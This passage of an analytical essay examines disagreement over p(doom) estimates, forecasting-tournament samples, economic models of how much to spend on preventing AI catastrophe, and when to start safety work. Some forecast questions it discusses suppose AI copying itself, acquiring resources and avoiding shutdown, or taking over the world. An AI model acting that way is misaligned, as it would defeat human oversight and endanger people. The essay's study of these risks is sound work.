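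Which outcome people treat as the default determines whether they multiply the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival. This was also the main thing the two sides misunderstood about each other. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics described the concerned group's position, they left out its first argument, that survival needs many things to go right.

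Another reader there argued that the burden of proof falls on the concerned, because no technology has ever come close to killing everyone and they must explain why the future will be different. A reply added that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people selected for their forecasting record is probably not good enough. The same commenter suspected that the concerned were biased, because people who work on AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right.

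But the superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within two years. Humanity's survival so far is also less reassuring than it looks, because every existing species has survived so far. And a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, depends on which events count as similar. AI could be compared to new technologies, which have never wiped out humanity, or to more capable species, which have wiped out many others. One concerned participant reasonably concluded that these conflicting comparisons should at least make people doubt very confident starting points. That is a stronger objection to the lowest final estimate among the sceptics, 0.0001 percent, than to an estimate of 5 or 20 percent.

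Evidence can change the estimates people draw from such comparisons. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct once humans appeared. But studying past extinctions can't settle whether advanced AI is more like a new species or a new machine.

### Who is in the sample

The institute chose the people in its 2023 project because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent doesn't show how widely experts in general differ. The tournament did not select people that way, but its experts were not a random sample either. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which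 concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the tournament's two groups may therefore come from who joined and who stayed rather than from expertise.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI specialists and found two clusters of opinion. Specialists in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off, while those in the other saw it as an agent likely to develop its own drives. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those more familiar with the concept were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

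Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism, but the evidence is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About 10 percent of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers who replied came from a single fellowship programme. The sceptics in the 2023 project are a strong counterexample. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain instrumental convergence, but they did not become much more worried.

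Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None clearly changed respondents' opinions. The Harvard event did raise estimates, with a 13-minute talk, a conversation of about 35 minutes in which Kestin offered counterarguments, and a round of questions. A live event may persuade better than a page of text, but this audience was self-selected and answered straight afterwards, in a survey the speaker had helped to run.

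The Harvard results also contradict the idea that familiarity raises concern. Before the talk, Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between how much people knew about the arguments and how high their estimates were. Afterwards, people who had known more beforehand gave lower estimates on average, because those new to the arguments had raised theirs the most. The newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. There was no later survey, so nobody knows whether either change lasted.

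### What new evidence could settle

A question is useful for settling a disagreement if its answer is uncertain and would change people's estimates. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 20 percent and sees a 35 percent chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. The forecaster would raise the estimate to 28 percent if that happens and lower it to 15.7 percent if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 20 percent, as consistency requires. The value of information measures how far the answer is expected to move the estimate, so a question about a shocking event has little value if the forecaster thinks the event is almost impossible.

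The participants and organisers of the 2023 project suggested about 250 such questions. One of the best asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. The median sceptic gave a positive finding a 1 percent chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened.

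Someone who gives catastrophe a very low probability must also think it unlikely that their estimate will rise many times over. A person at 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance to later reaching 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent. Sceptics could still change their minds a great deal, but only in response to something they now consider very unlikely.

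Researchers can find better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and used the answers to write 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters, nearly all superforecasters, then judged how likely each event was and how it would change their own estimates. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

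Even so, the best of the 75 questions had only 6.3 percent of the value of knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. That question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual, so a yes would come only after many people had died. The next best was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for over a year, or keep 5 percent of its adults from voting. The exact ranking is unreliable because it rests on eight people's quick judgements about very small probabilities, but the preference for questions about concrete harm matches what the sceptics said in 2023.

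The dispute about speed is the easiest of the factual disputes to settle, and some evidence is already available. The tournament's experts predicted that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and its superforecasters predicted 2035. AI won gold well before either date. But people who come to agree about speed may still disagree about danger. In the 2023 project, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk was 0.12 percent whether or not AI reached a coding milestone by 2030. Faster economic growth in the United States would not have changed the median person's estimate on either side.

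Evidence about alignment and society's response should matter more. Sceptics would become more worried if they saw demonstrations of harmful power-seeking or new lethal technologies, while progress in alignment research would reassure the concerned. Years of rapid AI progress without dangerous behaviour would also reassure them somewhat. New laws are harder to interpret, since governments might pass them because AI had become more dangerous.

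Evidence can affect the burden of proof only indirectly. If one side's short-run forecasts prove clearly better by 2030, its way of reasoning will deserve more trust, though how much more it deserves on events in 2100 is a matter of judgement. Many participants would also follow their peers. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6 percent if respected alignment researchers changed their minds, and rise to 32 percent if they did not. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people assume that peers they trust would only change their minds for a good reason.

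Researchers could fix the problem of who is in the sample without waiting for AI to develop. They could choose AI specialists at random to invite, work harder to keep them in the study and question them again months later. That would show how common each view is, though not which one is right.

Some decisions don't require the two sides to agree on a probability. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity justified the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

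## How does the value of prevention change as the probability rises?

Under the simple expected-value rule, a 25 percent probability of catastrophe justifies spending 25 times as much on prevention as a 1 percent probability does, which is inconsistent with the sceptic's position that the same policies suit both. That ratio holds only if the size of the loss and the share of the risk that an effort removes stay the same as the probability rises, and both may change.

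### What a country should spend

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculated what a country should spend if its people care only about their own lives. In his model, people divide their income between consumption, c, and prevention, x. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ, which falls as people spend more on prevention. If they survive, they enjoy the rest of their lives, which have the value V. They should therefore choose x to make

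u(c) + (1 − δ) × V

as large as possible, where u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consumption. They do best when one more dollar of prevention would be worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption. Let u′ be the satisfaction from that dollar of consumption, and δ′ the change in the risk from that dollar of prevention, which is negative. Then

u′ = −δ′ × V

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by c × u′ gives Jones's condition:

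x / c = η × δ × V / (c × u′)

The left side is spending on prevention relative to consumption. On the right, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American government agencies price small reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved, called the value of a statistical life. Since the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, a remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

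Jones assumes that η is at least 0.01, which he considers plausible but does not derive from data. With a 1 percent risk, the condition gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so people should spend about 1.8 percent as much on prevention as on consumption. With a 10 percent risk, the answer is 18 percent, or about 15 percent of income. On this rough calculation, spending does rise almost in proportion to the risk.

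The amount worth spending on prevention rises much more slowly with the risk in Jones's full model, where each further dollar achieves less than the one before. He assumes that only half of the risk can be eliminated, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that half, lowering a 1 percent risk to 0.75 percent. Even with prevention this expensive, the best policy at a 1 percent risk is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. The best share is 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk is 0.5 percent, and 23.2 percent if the risk is 2 percent, so each doubling of the risk adds about 7.5 points of GDP. Solving the same equation for a 10 percent risk gives about 40 percent of GDP, which is only two and a half times the share for a 1 percent risk.

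At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head, which makes these sums less strange than they look. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent, though he doubts that this was the ideal amount. He kept the 8.3 percent figure in slides from August 2025. In the abstract of his published chapter, he concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. That would be more than $310 billion a year in the United States, according to a January article from Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches.

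The best amount to spend on prevention is zero if even the first dollar is worth less than a dollar of consumption. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, this happens when the risk is below about 0.24 percent. It also happens at a 1 percent risk if prevention is only a fifth as effective as he assumes. Jones ran ten million simulations in which the risk varied from 0 to 2 percent and the other quantities also varied widely. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they don't show how likely prevention is to waste money.

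In Jones's model, the 0.03 percent chance of extinction by 2050 that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament would justify no spending, while the experts' 1.1 percent would justify spending roughly a tenth of GDP every year if the danger were 20 years away.

### Prevention for the sake of people alive today

Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also leave them out and use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

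The calculation has four steps:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people in the world, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

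About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them is about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. The benefits would then be more than 20 times the costs, using the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent.

All of this depends on how much the package would lower the risk, and the evidence for that is weak. Shulman and Thornley suggest that, across many imagined worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand, a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. With their cautious values, the package is worth $400 billion only if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.06 points. In Jones's baseline model, the first $400 billion would lower a 1 percent risk by only about 0.0045 points, less than a twentieth of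 the reduction Shulman and Thornley assume.

The package is also mostly about pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow no more than $10 billion for AI safety research and governance, out of about $320 billion in itemised costs. That small sum makes the AI measures easier to justify. On the same cautious values, $10 billion is well spent if it has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe on this scale. Someone with a p(doom) of only 0.1 percent could agree that the spending is worthwhile if they believed it would remove about a sixty-fifth of the risk.

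Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument from present lives to one that counts future generations, because counting them justifies too much. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future people never to exist, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for even a tiny reduction in the risk. They might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, for example. Voters would reject such a government, but they already accept spending that is worth its cost to them, which is all the argument from present lives requires. A higher probability of catastrophe strengthens both arguments.

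The benefit in this calculation depends on how much the probability falls, not on where it starts. Gowers's figure of eight million expected lives for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the same whether the risk falls from 30 to 29.9 percent or from 1 to 0.9 percent. Yet Gowers also writes that he avoided thinking about the subject because he feared what he would be obliged to do if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years. He wondered how he could then face his young grandson without making a big effort to reduce the risk. By this arithmetic, his reaction makes sense only if one person's effort achieves more when the risk is 30 percent than when it is 1 percent.

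### How much an effort changes the probability

Suppose a safeguard stops one in ten catastrophes, whatever their cause. It lowers a 1 percent risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 50 percent risk by 5 points. Its value therefore grows in proportion to the probability, consistent with the simple rule.

Other efforts may make the most difference when p(doom) is neither very low nor very high. If the outcome depends on many things, such as how hard it is to make AI safe and how careful companies are, one more effort changes the outcome only when the other factors are nearly balanced between survival and catastrophe. Humanity would probably survive without the effort if p(doom) is very low, and the effort would probably not be enough if it is very high.

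Log-odds are a convenient way to express this. The odds of catastrophe are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.25, or one to four, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. If an effort lowers the log-odds by a small fixed amount k, the probability falls by about

k × p × (1 − p)

Lowering the odds of catastrophe by a small fraction reduces its probability, p, the most when p is 50 percent. The reduction is equally small when p is 1 percent or 99 percent. The table compares an effort that removes a tenth of the risk with one that lowers the odds by a tenth.

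| Probability before the effort | Fall if the effort removes a tenth of the risk | Fall if the effort lowers the odds by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 2.6 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 1.0 point |
| 99% | 9.9 points | 0.1 points |

The two assumptions give nearly the same answer for probabilities up to about 10 percent. Under either one, someone whose estimate rises from 1 to 10 percent should value prevention nine or ten times as much. Above 50 percent the answers diverge completely, and for someone who puts the probability at 90 percent, the choice of assumption matters more than whether the right figure is 80 or 95 percent.

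Nobody has measured which assumption fits efforts to make AI safe, and forecasts from the 2023 project fit neither. The concerned group thought that solving alignment by 2030 would cut the risk by nine tenths, from 20 to 2 percent, while the sceptics thought it would cut the risk by a sixth, from 0.12 to 0.10 percent. These are medians from small groups, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the value of prevention rises faster than the probability here, since the concerned group's probability was about 170 times as high as the sceptics' and they would value a solution about 900 times as much. People with high estimates often have a particular danger in mind, and a remedy for it removes most of the risk they see.

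The value of prevention also depends on why a person is uncertain. Someone might put the probability of catastrophe at 50 percent because they think survival depends on choices people have yet to make. That person has good reason to support safety research. Someone else might give the same number because they think AI is either harmless by nature or impossible to control, and cannot tell which. They should expect safety research to achieve nothing, since it is unnecessary if AI is harmless and useless if AI is impossible to control. They might still want to find out which is true, if people could respond by not building the technology.

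### When catastrophe seems nearly certain

If prevention efforts remove a fixed share of the risk, they achieve the most when the risk is highest. If they shift the log-odds, they achieve about as much at 99 percent as at 1 percent, so anyone who would fund a project at 1 percent should also fund it at 99. A person who puts the probability at 99 percent may feel that there is no point in trying, but that conclusion requires the further belief that no available effort would work.

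Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent has normally allowed for the safety work they expect others to do, so they must think that work will almost certainly fail. Such a high estimate can be evidence that one more project of the same kind probably won't help much, though a different kind of effort might. If Roman Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control a superintelligence forever, research on controlling one has little value, but an agreement never to build one could remove nearly all of the risk.

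Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, describe another way in which high estimates could discourage action. People value a future benefit less if they might not live to enjoy it. Parents who care about their children still value what the children will enjoy, so having children partly makes up for the risk of one's own death, but not for the risk of human extinction. In a stable population that cares about its descendants as much as itself, a benefit next year is worth 1 − M times the same benefit today, where M is the yearly risk of extinction. A benefit 30 years away keeps 74 percent of its value if M is 1 percent, but only 21 percent if M is 5 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who accept a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

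This explains why someone with a high p(doom) might stop saving for old age. It is less convincing about prevention, because people in this model take the risk as given and cannot choose to reduce it. In Jones's model they can, and a higher risk makes them spend more on reducing it. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that people would support a measure if they believed it would lower the risk. A campaigner who persuades the public that the danger is great, but not that anything can be done, may therefore make action less likely. Growiec and Prettner did not test this theoretical prediction on people.

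### Whether precise figures matter

Some people conclude that the exact probability hardly matters. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a forum post, argues that a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe this century is enough to make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other threats each have a less than 1 percent chance of causing one. It also argues that researchers should try as many approaches to safety as they can, and that the list would be much the same at 1 percent as at 99 percent.

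The claim about other threats is doubtful. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next century at about 3 percent. If he is right, AI is a larger danger than pandemics if its risk is 10 percent, but a smaller one if its risk is 1 percent. The largest risk also isn't always the best one to spend money on. A commenter on the post pointed out that the size of a risk must be multiplied by how much one can change it.

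In the discussion, the post's author agreed with this and said that a fall from 10 to 1 percent and a fall from 99 to 90 percent both make the expected value of the future ten times as large. Only the second does, by raising the chance of survival from 1 to 10 percent. The first raises it from 90 to 99 percent, an increase of a tenth. But each adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so the two are equally valuable in that sense, which is the one that matters to someone deciding where to send money.

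Another commenter, who works on setting priorities, said they would prefer widely credible figures to billions of dollars for reducing the risk. Such figures help governments set budgets and help companies decide how long to test a model before releasing it. The probability can also determine whether a policy does good or harm. Suppose that a company's slowing down removes a quarter of the risk of an AI accident but adds a 2 percent chance that a reckless rival causes an equally bad outcome. If the accident risk is 4 percent, slowing down removes one percentage point of risk and adds two, but if it is 20 percent, slowing down removes five and adds two. The policy changes from harmful to helpful at 8 percent, which is well inside the range that the post treats as making little difference.

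The author eventually accepted a weaker claim, that precision beyond the order of magnitude probably doesn't matter. This is reasonable for a project that is clearly worth funding at a 1 percent probability of catastrophe and has no serious risks of its own. But the claim fails for choices near a threshold, such as whether to race or slow down, or, in Jones's model, what to do when unsure whether the risk is 0.1 or 0.5 percent.

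### The value of the future that prevention saves

If future generations count, the value of preventing an AI catastrophe also depends on how long humanity would last afterward. A high risk now might be a sign of high risks later, in which case prevention saves a shorter future. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), shows that this can entirely cancel out the effect of a higher probability.

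He begins with a simple model of Ord's. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction from all causes, r. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two centuries with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 percent, the future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

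Now suppose an effort removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival secures the value of this century, v, and the expected value of all later ones, v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The effort is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = f × v

If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. A pessimist thinks the effort is more likely to prevent extinction, but expects the future it saves to be shorter by the same proportion.

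In other versions of the model, prevention is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001 × v/r, which is 50 years of human existence if r is 0.2 percent but only six months if r is 20 percent. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, then removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v/r. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times as high should then value the effort a hundredth as much. If every century is instead worth v, even an effort that cut the risk in every century by a tenth would be worth only five ninths of a century at a 20 percent risk.

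Thorstad argues against the view that preventing existential catastrophe is astronomically valuable. His result doesn't undermine arguments based on people alive today. A century of human existence includes billions of lives, and in a blog post on the paper he calls its value "nothing to sneeze at". He also accepts that some efforts may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to living people alone, as Shulman and Thornley claim.

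The cancellation also depends on using the same r for this century and all later ones, but P(doom) is an estimate for one danger, often over a few decades. If this century's risk is p and every later century's is r, the effort is worth f × p × v/r. Someone who raises their estimate of p from 10 to 20 percent, without becoming more pessimistic about later centuries, should therefore value prevention twice as much.

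### A short period of danger

Many pessimists think the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a time of perils, in which humanity has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid it. If people survive this period, they may be safe for a very long time. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20 percent a century during the dangerous period and much lower afterwards. The table gives these values in centuries of human existence.

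| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Effort to prevent catastrophe is very valuable only if the danger is brief and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person has a 64 percent chance of surviving to Monday and should do a great deal to improve that chance. The second will almost certainly die within weeks and would do better to enjoy the time left.

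In Thorstad's formula, a higher risk makes prevention more valuable only up to a point, which depends on how long the danger lasts. When the risk after the dangerous period is tiny, nearly all of the value is proportional to r(1 − r)^(N − 1), where r is the risk per century during that period and N is the number of centuries it lasts. This expression is largest when r is 1/N. If the danger lasts one century, the value rises until the risk reaches 100 percent. If it lasts two, the value peaks at a risk of 50 percent a century, and if it lasts ten, at 10 percent.

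Thorstad doubts that the danger will be brief. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive, and later technology will probably be more powerful still. He considers several reasons for expecting safety anyway:

- **Growing wisdom.** Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that unity can only do so much. A world government would have 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as a country with 5 percent of the world's people, and less than seven times as much as China or India, which each have over 15 percent. The risk would have to fall far more than that.
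- **Growing wealth.** The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies have more to lose and less need for further consumption, so they will spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that in this model the risk comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. He also doubts that countries will spend the ideal amount, since each would rather leave the cost to others.
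- **Settling other planets.** Colonies would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 a century, and a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would probably not be stopped by a few settlers on Mars.

He sets aside the argument that matters most for p(doom), which is that advanced AI could end the dangerous period. Controllable AI might help people prevent engineered pandemics, wars and the release of other dangerous AI systems. In that case, most of the risk would come during the transition to advanced AI, and surviving it would secure a long future. But controllable AI could also help people invent new weapons, so surviving the transition would not guarantee safety.

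Forecasts from the 2023 project fall between these views. The concerned group put the risk over the next thousand years at 40 percent and expected most of it before 2100, which leaves an average of no more than about 3 percent a century afterwards. If this century's risk is 20 percent and every later century's is 3 percent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about two thirds of a century. That is nearly seven times the tenth of a century given by Thorstad's simple model, though still far from astronomical. The estimate may be too low, because the group's severe outcomes included disasters that humanity would survive, and because the risk might keep falling after the first thousand years.

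A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post presenting Thorstad's argument, thought that even his lowest figure for the later risk, 0.01 percent a century, was implausibly high, because it would leave humanity almost no chance of lasting ten billion years. The commenter added that engineers routinely make failures thousands of times less likely, and that a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to break than an aeroplane. But engineers made aeroplanes safe by studying crashes, which would be impossible after an extinction.

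A better reply is that the later risk is uncertain. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Suppose someone puts this century's risk at 20 percent and sees a 90 percent chance that it stays there and a 10 percent chance that it drops to 0.01 percent per century after this one. The expected value of surviving this century is then 0.9 × 5 plus 0.1 × 10,000, or about 1,000 centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 20 centuries, 200 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20 percent. Even a one in 2,000 chance of such a drop would double the value of that reduction compared with a constant 20 percent risk. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that the danger will be brief,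 but to keep the value of prevention low he would have to show that a brief danger is almost impossible.

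## Why act now instead of waiting?

How much the world loses by waiting to prevent an AI catastrophe depends on how soon AI may become dangerous, how long the remedy takes to prepare, whether an opportunity to act is passing, and whether anyone could undo a mistake.

### How long the remedy takes

Suppose Maya and Leo both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10 percent, but Maya expects dangerous AI in three years and Leo expects it in thirty. Suppose also that a system for checking that every country keeps to a safety agreement would remove all of the risk, but would take six years to build. If both were certain of their dates, neither would have a reason to start today, because Maya would finish three years too late and Leo could wait 24 years and still finish on time.

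Nobody can be certain of the date, though, and uncertainty gives both of them a reason to start. Treat three and thirty years as their median dates, and assume that in every year dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving if it has not arrived already. If M is the median in years, the chance that it still has not arrived after t years is

2^(−t/M)

For Maya, six years is twice the median, so the remedy has a 25 percent chance of being ready in time.

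| | Maya (median 3 years) | Leo (median 30 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the remedy is in time if work starts today | 25% | 87% |
| Chance if work starts in a year | 20% | 85% |
| Fall in p(doom) from starting today | 2.5 points | 8.7 points |
| Part of that fall lost by waiting a year | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

Maya loses more than Leo by delaying the remedy, even though Leo has more to gain from it. If catastrophe means extinction and only people now alive count, a year's delay adds about 42 million expected deaths on Maya's dates and 16 million on Leo's.

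Expecting the danger even sooner can make it less urgent to start on a slow remedy. Someone with a median of one year would lose only about 0.08 points by waiting a year, because a six-year project would almost certainly finish too late. That person should look for something faster, and so should Maya. A rough remedy that takes one year and removes half the risk would lower her p(doom) by 4 points, compared with 2.5 for the thorough one. Leo has the same p(doom), but the rough remedy would lower his by 4.9 points and the thorough one by 8.7, so he should choose the thorough one. Slowing AI down would also help Maya. If dangerous AI came three years later than she expects, the six-year remedy's chance of being ready in time would double to 50 percent.

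Some remedies may take longer than six years. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the chance of world-changing AI within a few years at more than 10 percent and wrote that protective measures could not realistically be ready by then. He thought adequate information security could take years to build, and that alignment needed scientific breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict, so even decades might not be enough.

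### Planning for an early date

Some people who worry about AI argue that the world should finish preparing by the date when human-level AI has a 10 percent chance of existing, rather than a 50 percent chance. The two dates can be far apart. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord estimates when AI will be able to take over the world if its goals are wrong, and will have doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. In March 2026, he gave this a 10 percent chance of happening within three years, a 50 percent chance by 2038, and a 10 percent chance of taking more than a century.

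Suppose such AI brings a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if it arrives before the preparations are complete, and a 5 percent risk if it arrives after. On Ord's dates, finishing the preparations by 2038 leaves a total risk of 12.5 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the AI arrives first. Finishing by 2029 leaves 6.5 percent, so each year gained between those dates lowers the risk by about two thirds of a percentage point on average. After 2038, the median date, Ord spreads 40 percent of the probability over almost ninety years, so a year gained in that period lowers the risk by only about 0.07 points.

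People should keep moving the deadline earlier as long as the risk removed by finishing another year sooner justifies the added cost. That could mean accepting a 5 percent chance of being too late for a cheap measure and a 30 percent chance for an expensive one, so 10 percent isn't a general rule. The median date is a poor default because it would be the right deadline only by coincidence, and anyone who plans for it accepts an even chance of being too late.

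Ord thinks the uncertainty over dates will probably last until the events are upon us, so officials who wait for experts to agree would be left with only crude responses. He also warns ministers against picking whichever credible date they like best. If a volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the town beside it can't ignore the danger just because experts also find it credible that nothing will happen.

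If the early date turns out to be wrong, people mainly lose the slower work they gave up. Founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department can take five or ten years to produce results. Ord thinks a book, for example, needs about five years to have a real impact. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. He would have lost far more by never founding Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It began in 2009 and now has more than 10,000 members.

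The book looks much less worthwhile under other people's forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a 50 percent chance that AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks by 2030. If a book stops mattering once such AI arrives, one begun in 2026 would keep less than half its value. But even Kokotajlo gives at least a 10 percent chance that such AI arrives after 2050, and someone who planned only for 2028 would be unprepared for that.

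Ord therefore recommends preparing for a range of dates. He wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for an early arrival of advanced AI, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be focusing too much on that possibility. They may also lose credibility if the dates they name pass without incident. A society can prepare for several dates more easily than one person can, since some people can work on emergency measures while others train the researchers of the 2040s.

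### Which work should come first

Some kinds of work lose more from delay than others. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may learn that the danger came from a different source, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

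Other effects favour early work. If a movement is training specialists for the wrong danger, changing course sooner wastes fewer careers. People who gain education and political influence earlier have longer to use them. Money invested at a few percent a year above inflation pays for twice as much work after two or three decades. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work later.

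Ord also considered serial depth, the number of stages people must complete one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are, and deep research may work the same way. He was least sure of this effect. Examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years earlier, which might not outweigh the risk of working on the wrong problem.

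He concluded that people should first build general resources and decide on a direction, leaving most research on specific dangers until later. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These were his rough judgements, and he allowed for exceptions, such as early research that shows whether a danger is real or persuades academics to take it seriously.

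Some of the first readers objected that this left too little room for direct work. One wrote that a movement needs real research to attract researchers, and that people learn things from trying to solve a problem that they can't learn from planning. Another pointed out that if AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, and most safety research will happen after year 20, early work will make up a much larger share of the total if AI arrives in 10. I think this is a good answer to nearsightedness, because although early research is more likely to be misdirected, hardly any other research will exist if AI arrives soon.

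Ord's analysis supports different priorities now than it did in 2014, even though the expected date of human-level AI has hardly changed. In 2014 he relied on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. His own median is now 2038, for a somewhat different threshold. The time left has fallen from about 26 years to 12, with a 10 percent chance of three or less, and researchers can now study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. Both changes favour direct work. When a moderator reposted the essay in January 2026, the few people who replied thought the movement should have put more into growth and less into research over the previous decade. Even if they are right, growth now has less time to produce results.

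### Irreversible decisions

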